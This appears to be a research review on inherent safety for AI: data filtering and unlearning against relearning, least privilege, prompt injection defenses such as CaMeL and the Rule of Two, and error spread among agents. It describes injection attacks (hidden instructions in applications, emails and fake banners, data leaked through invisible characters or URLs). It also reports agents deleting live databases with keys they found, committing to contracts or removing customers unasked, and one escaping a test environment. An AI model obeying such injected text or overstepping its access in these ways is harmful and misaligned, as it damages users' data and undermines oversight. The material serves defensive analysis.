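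The main weakness of the experiment is that even the unfiltered model had little specialist knowledge. The team stopped training once that model passed 50 percent on the standard test, only slightly above the score from always picking the longest answer. The result shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of specialist knowledge out of a model for a long time. It is weaker evidence that filtering would work on a model that would otherwise have become an expert.

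### Filtering words, and training against them

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole article, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's abilities in biology, a neighboring subject. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them.

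Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering worked better on larger models. The largest model with blanked-out words predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams, but did not do noticeably worse on science and humanities questions outside biology.

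Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical 20 percent of their training text and also trained the model to get worse at predicting part of it. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the removed documents. The table shows the results for their largest models, which have about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns show how much less likely each model rated the correct answers than an unfiltered model did, so higher numbers mean worse answers. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one.

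| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering plus steps against the removed text | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2,090,000 |

Before any tampering, unlearning looks best because it worsens the model's medical answers the most, but training on 150,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, reverses it. Training against the removed text takes about 20 times as many tokens to undo as filtering alone. That is still only 2.09 million tokens, about a hundredth of a percent of the model's pretraining data.

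These figures are hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering withstood 305 million tokens. The different measures probably explain part of the gap, since a model can get much better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their style and vocabulary, while the WMDP questions require particular facts. Medicine is also a broad subject that comes up constantly on ordinary web pages, so more of it gets past a filter. Nobody can yet give a general figure for how long filtering lasts, the way an engineer can for a relief valve.

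### Knowledge in a removable part

Filters also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. A looser filter would discard fewer harmless documents but let more hazardous ones through.

Their alternative leaves the dangerous text in the training set but confines what the model learns from it to a reserved part of the network, made up of 2 to 3 percent of the units in each layer. Text labeled as dangerous changes only this part. For some of the text labeled as safe, they switch the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole network. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

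This method tolerates missing labels because the reserved part of the model becomes specialized, and unlabeled dangerous text then mostly changes that part too. The researchers trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the dangerous subject, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount.

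The method also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 350 fine-tuning steps to relearn biology, compared with 325 to 350 after filtering and 50 after RMU. The method slowed the learning of everything else by about 5 percent.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with a separate add-on module for each sensitive subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module gave nearly the same result as training without that subject's text. When they labeled only half of the data, their model predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 60 percent of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model would after 85 percent.

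Another route starts with an ordinary model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) apply unlearning, then train a new network to imitate the result, a process called distillation. The new network copies the old one's behavior without the suppressed knowledge. In a version that needs less computing, they partly scramble the old network with random numbers and repair it by the same kind of imitation. At its strongest, this version matched the tamper resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the computing and labels for only 0.01 percent of the data. On a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, it lowered general-knowledge scores by about 5 percent, which the researchers attribute to using too little text for the repair.

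These methods are like making a dangerous chemical and then destroying it. Until the deletion, the developer holds a complete, dangerous model that a thief could steal. A model trained on filtered data never acquires much of the dangerous knowledge, so filtering is closer to Kletz's idea.

### Narrower and smaller models

Substitution would mean using a model that can do the job without the dangerous capability. A homework assistant doesn't need advanced knowledge of virology, though a model used in a vaccine laboratory might. Roland and colleagues' design has four modules that a provider can switch on or off, so one training run offers 16 combinations. Filtering the training data would require a separate run for each combination, which few companies could afford for their largest models.

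A model built for one job can also do it better than a larger general-purpose model. Rathi and Radford needed a program to pick out medical words. On their test, a pair of small models trained for this task on educational web pages scored 0.88 out of 1, while a general-purpose model more than three times the size scored 0.81. The small pair is less dangerous too, because it can label a sentence about a virus but wasn't trained to answer questions about one.

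A narrow model can still be unsafe if it specializes in something dangerous. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses two biological models whose developers left dangerous data out of training. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excludes many viral proteins. Other researchers then fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes, which improved some of the abilities the exclusion was meant to limit.

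The nearest equivalent of moderation is a smaller model, which has the same kinds of ability in weaker form. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in, and Shilov and colleagues used biology, because their models were too small for tests of dangerous capabilities to be informative. This weakness provides a safety margin, but it also makes the model less useful in every subject. The margin shrinks as developers find ways to get more ability from the same number of parameters.

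Some of these proposals move the hazard instead of removing it. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, and Shilov and colleagues suggest something similar. Fewer people could then misuse the complete model, but someone would have to guard it, much as moving chlorine from city water plants to one bleach factory leaves more chlorine at the factory.

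### Where a model differs from a tank

A plant that stores no methyl isocyanate can't leak any unless someone brings it in, but dangerous information left out of an AI model's training is easy to supply later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the model the relevant abstract with each question. Models trained on filtered data answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the same point about online search, which can give a model abilities that its training left out.

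O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is persuasive for a single fact in a single abstract, but less so for a task that involves combining many papers and correcting mistakes, where a capable model could save a novice months. Developers can also restrict what a model's search tools can reach, but that is a separate safeguard.

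General ability is harder still to remove, because every subject contributes to it. Roland and colleagues trained models on children's stories, leaving out those on certain topics. On one missing topic, the model still did as well as an ordinary model would after 65 percent of its training, since most of what it needed was general English. The gap widened in larger models, which is encouraging. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse at much larger sizes, if models can learn a dangerous skill from a few documents that slip past the filter or a few examples in a prompt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data alone.

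Useful and harmful knowledge also overlap. In Glarou and Jaggi's table, every method that hurt performance in medicine also hurt performance in biology. The overlap is probably greater in cybersecurity, because the ability to find flaws helps both people who fix them and people who exploit them. Roland and colleagues concede that it may be impossible for any method to separate two capabilities that overlap heavily.

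Filtering works least well on behavior. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better when the target is precise. Instructions for altering a virus depend on facts from a small number of documents, but rudeness or willingness to help with a crime needs no special facts. A model may also have to see examples of bad behavior to recognize it.

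Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation. Their token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered one, apparently because it only had to detect unfamiliar words. Toxic sentences, by contrast, are usually made of familiar words. Filtering is also limited in what it can do about a model that deceives its users or resists correction, because these are tendencies, like toxicity.

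### Easier to analyze, or only less harmful?

Lee and colleagues trained one model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network trained to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Two models can therefore pass the same tests, yet an attacker could recover a capability much more easily from the one that once had it.

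Filtering gives an analyst better evidence than test results do, because if a model's training data contained nothing about a subject, the analyst does not have to list every jailbreak that might extract it. Similarly, removing the chlorine from the cooling tower made the whole fault tree expression false, whatever the unlisted causes were. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for developers to argue for safety in this way. It points out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes did not crash, and gives changes to pretraining as an example of such a decision in AI development.

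But a filter never makes the term exactly false, and it covers only the subjects that somebody thought to name. The rest of the model's behavior is as hard to predict as before, and some of it gets stranger. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models, when asked about bone cysts, answered that they were a type of bacteria. It could distinguish medical text from other text but was poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so developers could not easily set different rules for the two.

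Filtering therefore makes a model less harmful in the chosen subject and shortens the analysis of that one hazard. Outside analysts can use the shorter analysis only if the developer explains what it removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering in 2025, but none said precisely what they had filtered, how much, or how well it had worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit material, but leaves filters aimed at individual harms for future models.

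## Limiting what a deployed AI system can reach

Filtering training data limits what a model knows, but an agent can do great harm with ordinary knowledge. Any programming student could write a command that deletes a company's records. The damage depends mostly on what the deploying company has connected the agent to, such as files, bank accounts, passwords and outgoing email. Like the model's knowledge, these connections correspond to a chemical plant's inventory of hazardous material. The deploying company controls them, but only the developer controls what the model learned.

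### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for protecting stored information. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident, as a small tank limits a spill. It also reduces the number of ways powerful programs can affect each other, so people have fewer programs to check when something goes wrong.

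Another of the principles is to refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually blocks something a program needs, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions leaves a gap that may go unnoticed.

Suppose a company's agent reads supplier invoices that arrive by email and pays them from an account that holds $400,000. Most invoices are for less than $5,000.

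| What the company does | Most the agent can lose in a day |
|---|---|
| Gives the agent full use of the account | $400,000 |
| Also instructs it never to pay more than $5,000 | $400,000 |
| Has the bank refuse payments over $5,000 and totals over $20,000 a day | $20,000 |
| Lets the agent prepare payments, which a clerk must release | Nothing, unless the clerk releases a bad one |

The instruction makes a large loss less likely but not impossible. If the agent ignored it once in 100,000 payments and made 50 payments a day, the company could expect one violation in about eight years of working days. That estimate holds only if violations happen at random, and someone who finds wording that gets an invoice past the instruction can use it again the next day.

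The bank's limit holds whether the problem is a misread invoice, a hostile email or an unforeseen fault in the model, just as negative feedback in a reactor works whatever the fault. Analysts can study this simple limit instead of the complex model.

The limit works only if the bank enforces it, the agent cannot raise it, and the agent cannot reach another account. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar problem with file access. To know whether a user could ever open a file, an analyst must also ask whether the user can change the file's permissions, whether the user can change who may change them, and so on. The limit covers only money, so the agent could still email the customer list to a stranger.

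A limit also does not keep an agent to its task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the limits, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. The guide uses "maximum completed effect" for the worst result an agent can produce before another independent decision. The right-hand column of the table gives this figure.

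### Prompt injection

An agent that reads email or web pages takes in text written by strangers, who can hide instructions in it. This attack is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may follow the instruction.

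Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by passing the typed text to the database through a separate channel, which the database never treats as a command. A language model has no such channel, because it receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence of tokens. David C therefore thinks that nobody may ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

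Developers can train models to ignore instructions in outside text, mark that text as data, or run a filter to detect attacks. These measures make attacks harder, but an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. The programmer Simon Willison argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks is a failure, because attackers will look for the 1 percent it misses.

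David C recommends that ordinary software, rather than a model's judgment, limit what the system can do. Citing an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, he says that while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A company would not let a random correspondent issue refunds, so a model reading that correspondent's email should not be able to issue them either.

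### Breaking the dangerous combination

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) identifies three properties that are dangerous together:

- **A:** the agent processes text from untrusted sources.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. In Meta's example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack requires all three properties. The owner can block it by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), running it without real data (removing B), or letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person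 approves the draft (removing C).

An analyst can apply the rule without knowing how an attacker will word the message. However, an agent that processes untrusted input and can communicate externally can still send spam to thousands of people, even without access to private data. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against such abuse or against an agent's own mistakes, and that it does not replace least privilege.

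*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs for such agents. The guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
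| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a yes, a no or a number | Get its own document misfiled |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
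| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside data | Corrupt the data in the program |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step but not the reply |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. With the map-reduce design, a malicious file can at worst be mistaken for an invoice, and its writer could have achieved the same result by sending a false invoice.

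An email assistant is harder to protect. Even if it fixes its plan in advance, a hidden instruction in a message could make it search for confidential information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters, which a careful user reviewing the draft might miss. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they rely on the current kind of language model, and they recommend building agents that can do less.

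### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, combines the dual-model and code designs. Willison, who proposed the dual-model design in 2023, explains it with an example in which a user asks an agent to look up Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of a meeting the next day:

1. A "privileged" model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the last email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder.
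2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address.
3. The software that runs the program labels the address as coming from an untrusted source, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the software checks a policy. If the policy allows mail only to trusted addresses and this one is unknown, the software stops and asks the user.

The dual-model design alone lacks the last two steps, so an attacker who wrote the email could replace Bob's address with their own and receive the reminder.

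CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add an action to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as keeping the agent's sequence of tool calls within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside text can still determine which branch of the plan the program follows and change the values the program handles. The policies are meant to stop the harmful changes.

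The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The user's request is trustworthy. It does not contain text that the user copied from an attacker's website, for example.
- The privileged model writes a sensible program. CaMeL does not prevent it from planning something harmful by mistake.
- Someone has written suitable policies and keeps them up to date.
- The software tracks every dependency. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that other researchers found cases it misses, when an untrusted value affects a trusted one only through the program's choice of branch.
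- The agent works alone. The guarantee can fail when one protected agent passes text to another.

Attackers can also exploit the branches that a plan allows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose plans may have to allow for pop-ups. A fake cookie banner can then misdirect the agent, and extra models checking the screen struggled to tell fake banners from real ones.

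### What the protection costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30 percent), while SecureClaw completed 59. The SecureClaw researchers had to adapt CaMeL's software to run it, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

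Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks, which a main agent divided among specialized helpers. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the model had to finish its plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for that.

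On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the share of successful attacks from 12.9 percent to 0.2 percent. But without CaMeL, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, and Anthropic's Fable 5 resisted all but about 1.5 percent. A company might reasonably ask why it should give up 13 points of usefulness for CaMeL when strong models resist nearly all attacks without it.

The attacks in a benchmark are fixed, while real attackers adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers beat every leading model at least some of the time. The benchmark result is therefore good evidence about common attacks but poor evidence about determined ones. The case for CaMeL is strongest where a single successful attack would do great harm.

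Benchmarks can also make a protected agent look more useful than it would be in practice. In *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses tasks that change as the agent works, the older model GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with any of the tested defenses than without one. The best performer, a Meta model trained to resist injected instructions, completed 53.4 percent, compared with about 80 percent on the AgentDojo benchmark.

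### Agents that destroyed data

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task for the startup PocketOS in April when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach and delete the live database, and the backups were lost too.

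An agent's real permissions therefore include those of every key it can find. If the key had been read-only, or if the backups had required a different key, the agent could have done much less damage.

In July, the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) described a similar accident. Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for the test copy and destroyed it. The developer had given the model unlimited rights, and the backups restored only part of the data.

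Neither accident involved an attacker. Both agents could access and change a sensitive system, but they were apparently not reading hostile text, so the Rule of Two would have allowed them, although least privilege would not. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products, and without the number of agents in use, the count does not show how often such accidents happen.

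Some limits have also failed. *Smart AI Agents and Data Security* (way0utwest, 2026), a blog post for database administrators, reports that agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have broken into outside organizations, Google's during a security test and Anthropic's after escaping a test environment. These break-ins weaken the claim that a permission limits the worst outcome whatever the model does, because that is true only if the model cannot break the software that enforces the permission. This becomes harder to assume as models get better at finding security flaws.

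Security agencies have responded with advice close to least privilege. On May 1, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organizations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access". Cybersecurity Dive quotes its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information. TinyFish reports that it also asks organizations to assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritize containment and the ability to undo actions over efficiency.

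In August the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) drew attention to an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they had asked for. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that the agent could not undo this. Reviewing an agent's actions afterward works only if they can be reversed, so a person has to prevent the irreversible ones.

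### One model for two groups of users

A developer can also limit who may use a capability. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 as the version for general use, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

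This arrangement lets people who repair software use abilities that would be dangerous if everyone had them. But restricting access to Mythos protects the public only as far as Fable's safeguards hold, because a user who got past them would have the same abilities. If Anthropic had trained Fable without the dangerous knowledge, a jailbreak would have exposed little, but the company would have had to train a second model.

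Vetting reduces the number of people who can misuse the unrestricted version, but it doesn't limit the harm that one of them could do. An approved organization can have a password stolen or employ someone dishonest. Anthropic could combine vetting with limits on each customer's use, so that a stolen account would be less useful to a thief.

### Permissions that combine, and people who click yes

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that can only search for files and move them. Injected text could make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. An agent that can read private files and open web pages can leak data even without an email tool, because it can put the data in the address of a page it requests.

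Least privilege makes an AI agent easier to analyze as well as less harmful, because fewer permissions leave fewer combinations to check, just as fewer parts do in an industrial plant.

Agents are also useful largely because they have broad access. Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit its rule, such as work that runs in the background with nobody to approve it. Companies can avoid part of the conflict by changing an agent's permissions during a task. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet without access to private data. The system then permanently turns off the agent's outside communication and gives it access to internal systems. OpenAI's guide suggests that a coding agent should be able to propose a change but not put it into use. These arrangements suit tasks with clear stages, but not an assistant that must keep moving between a private inbox and the web.

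Many designs rely on a person to approve actions that the design itself cannot make safe. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer will see a harmful request about once in 100 days, after thousands of harmless ones, and will probably have stopped reading them. Willison notes that even the security expert Troy Hunt fell for a fraudulent email when he was tired from travel. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability is that protection should be so easy to use that people apply it correctly out of habit. Requiring approval only for payments, deletions and messages to strangers would give the user fewer requests to read, but the user would then have to trust the limits on everything else.

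### Which of these measures are inherent

Companies often describe safeguards as "built in", but most of the measures in use are active or procedural in Hendershot's sense.

| Measure | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data the agent does not need, or never creating a key | Inherent | Nothing is left to leak or misuse |
| Giving the agent a test copy without real data | Inherent | A less hazardous material replaces the original |
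| Running it on a computer with no network connection | Passive | The gap works without a signal or a decision |
| Permission checks, spending limits, CaMeL's policies | Active | Software has to check each request |
| Filters that look for attacks or dangerous questions | Active | Software has to run and also recognize the danger |
| Approval by a person, vetting of customers | Procedural | Someone has to do it properly every time |
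| Instructions to the model | Procedural | They work only if the model follows them |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Refusing a permission removes the hazard from the agent's point of view, but the data still exists, and software has to keep the agent from reaching it. This software is more reliable than a filter because it does not have to judge what a text means. It can still contain a flaw, and it protects nothing if someone leaves a key in the code.

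A permission is also much easier to change than a tank. A company that replaced a 40-ton tank with a small one would need money and months to put the old one back, but an administrator can restore an agent's full access in seconds, perhaps to meet a deadline. The extra access may then stay in place because everything seems to work.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for this weakness in the published safety frameworks of leading AI developers. They applied Leveson's STPA and two related methods to an imaginary company whose agents write its code. The published documents name someone who may widen an agent's use before a safety audit, but nobody with matching authority to narrow it. They describe the software that enforces access rules but not who writes the rules. Reviewers check each code change separately,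 so no one is responsible for noticing when many small changes together loosen the limits. The study used only public documents, so the developers may have such people without saying so.

One remedy is to make access expire. OpenAI's guide recommends short-lived credentials that work for only one task, so an agent loses that access unless someone renews it. A company can also check its logs and withdraw permissions its agents haven't used. An agent that prepares the annual accounts may then lose a permission it needs once a year, and an employee will have to ask for it back.

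## Complexity and coupling in AI systems

Permissions limit what each agent can do, but analysts cannot tell from them how several agents will affect each other. Many companies now build pipelines in which one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, and Perrow's theory seems to fit such systems well. Still, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly cautions that applying the theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the actual interactions in that deployment.

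### Five agents and one file of notes

Suppose a software company uses five AI agents to fix bugs in its product. One reads customers' bug reports, another finds the faulty code, and the other three write, test and release a fix. All five run on the same language model and keep their findings in a shared notes file. Each agent starts as soon as the previous one finishes, so a fix can reach customers minutes after a report arrives.

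The pipeline has all four of the design features that Perrow thought make complex interactions more likely.

| Feature | In the pipeline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared components | The same model writes and tests the fixes | The tester misses whatever the writer misunderstood |
| Proximity | The agents work on the same files | One agent overwrites another's work |
| Hidden feedback | Agents read notes that they wrote earlier | An agent's guess comes back looking like an established fact |
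| Indirect measurement | Staff read the agents' reports instead of checking the product | "All tests passed" may mean that the tester ran very few |

The shared model is probably the most serious of these. If the writer makes a mistake in one fix out of ten and the tester misses one mistake out of ten, one fix in a hundred goes live with a mistake. If the tester misses half of the writer's mistakes because it misreads the code in the same way, five in a hundred do.

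The pipeline is also tightly coupled, since its steps have a fixed order and no pauses. But the company can easily add slack by holding each fix for an hour, releasing it to 1 percent of customers first, and keeping the old version ready. Unlike a tank of MIC, a queue of unreleased fixes does no harm unless attackers are already exploiting one of the bugs. AI systems can therefore often avoid the conflict between adding slack and keeping the inventory small.

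*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argues that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. People cannot see why a neural network produced an output, so they may not know where an error began or recognize a near miss. AI systems can also act too fast for people to intervene. Maas shares Sagan's concern that added safeguards can fail quietly and make people overconfident. He cites the 2003 incidents in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft and operators may have approved mistaken requests out of habit.

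He allowed two exceptions, neither of which applies in war. Slow human institutions sometimes stand between an algorithm's decision and its effect, as when a court considers a computer's sentencing advice. In fields such as health care, everyone involved also has an interest in safety and a reason to share what they learn.

Maas wrote before companies used language models as agents and described his advice on preventing such accidents as largely speculative. Like Perrow, he gave no accident rate, so his argument cannot be used to estimate how often AI accidents will happen. The exceptions are more useful because they present coupling as a feature of a particular deployment rather than of AI in general.

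*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) lists "strong coupling" as a risk, meaning that agents are so close and so similar that they rely on each other even when some of them are doing harm. This differs from Perrow's tight coupling, which is a lack of slack. Agents that exchange messages once a day could be strongly coupled in the paper's sense, and a longer pause between messages would not help.

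Darius and colleagues drew their list from scenarios and earlier research, not from measurements of working systems. Too little communication is also on the list. In one experiment they cite, two agents that could not communicate kept blocking each other in a narrow passage. Cutting connections between agents therefore does not always make a system safer.

### How errors spread between agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and MIT researchers, compared a single agent with four ways of organizing a group of agents. It covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test, and gave each arrangement the same total computing budget. The tests included financial analysis, office work, programming and planning in Minecraft.

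| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures compared with a single agent | Turns per task | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, whose answers the system simply combines | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| A coordinator that checks the others' work | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 | 4.4 |
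| A coordinator, plus messages between the others | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the amplification factor in the last column from the records of each run, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factor of 17 for independent agents does not mean that they failed 17 times as often as a single agent. The third column, calculated from the average completion rates, shows that they failed about 18 percent more often. Kim and colleagues put the increase at 10 to 30 percent. In their statistical analysis, the amplification factor did not help to predict success once they had allowed for other measures, such as efficiency.

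Simple probability also rules out the literal reading. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a bound for *n* agents that work on separate parts of a task, each with an independent error probability *p*. If any error spoils the result, the group fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *np*. With four agents and *p* = 0.05, this is 18.5 percent, or 3.7 times the rate for one agent. If a coordinator catches three-quarters of the errors, the failure rate falls to 4.9 percent, about the same as for one agent. When agents share a model, their errors are often not independent, and the coordinator may miss the same errors that the other agents make.

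A coordinator can spread errors as well as catch them. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted a false statement and counted how many agents adopted it. In chains of agents, the statement advanced one step at a time. In systems with a central coordinator, it reached all the other agents almost as soon as the coordinator accepted it.

Studies differ on which arrangement of agents is most resilient to errors. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reports experiments with deliberately faulty agents, using the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Accuracy fell least in hierarchies (by 5.5 percent), more in flat groups (10.5) and most in chains (23.7). In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lost, delayed or corrupted messages in more than 29,000 runs. Flat groups completed 53.0 percent of their tasks, compared with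 3.3 percent for chains and 3.2 percent for hierarchies.

The two results are compatible if the benefit comes from a second source of information. In the 2024 experiments, the agent at the top of the hierarchy saw several versions of the answer, so it could reject a bad one. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the flat groups gained nearly all their advantage at the last step, when one agent handed its evidence to another for checking. If that message was lost, the checker in a flat group could often get the evidence another way. This did not help when the same fault reached every path. Switching to a flat group rescued 19 to 27 percent of the failed runs, but switching to another model rescued less than 5 percent.

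Zhou and colleagues also found that about a fifth of the failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When part of a message was missing, the share was 76 percent, because the remaining text still looked complete. A damaged file is often easier to notice because it will not open.

Errors can also spread before anyone could notice them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded steps between an error and its first symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In one of the systems, 90 percent of the runs contained evidence against the error, but no agent used it. A check before the final action could often have found such evidence.

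The way errors spread between agents can be predictable when the workflow is fixed. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran each task with and without a planted error, measured how much each agent's input and output changed, and combined these measurements along the paths between agents. In a simplified version, if one agent passes on 80 percent of an error and the next passes on 50 percent, 40 percent gets through. If another path carries 30 percent to the same place, the total is 70 percent.

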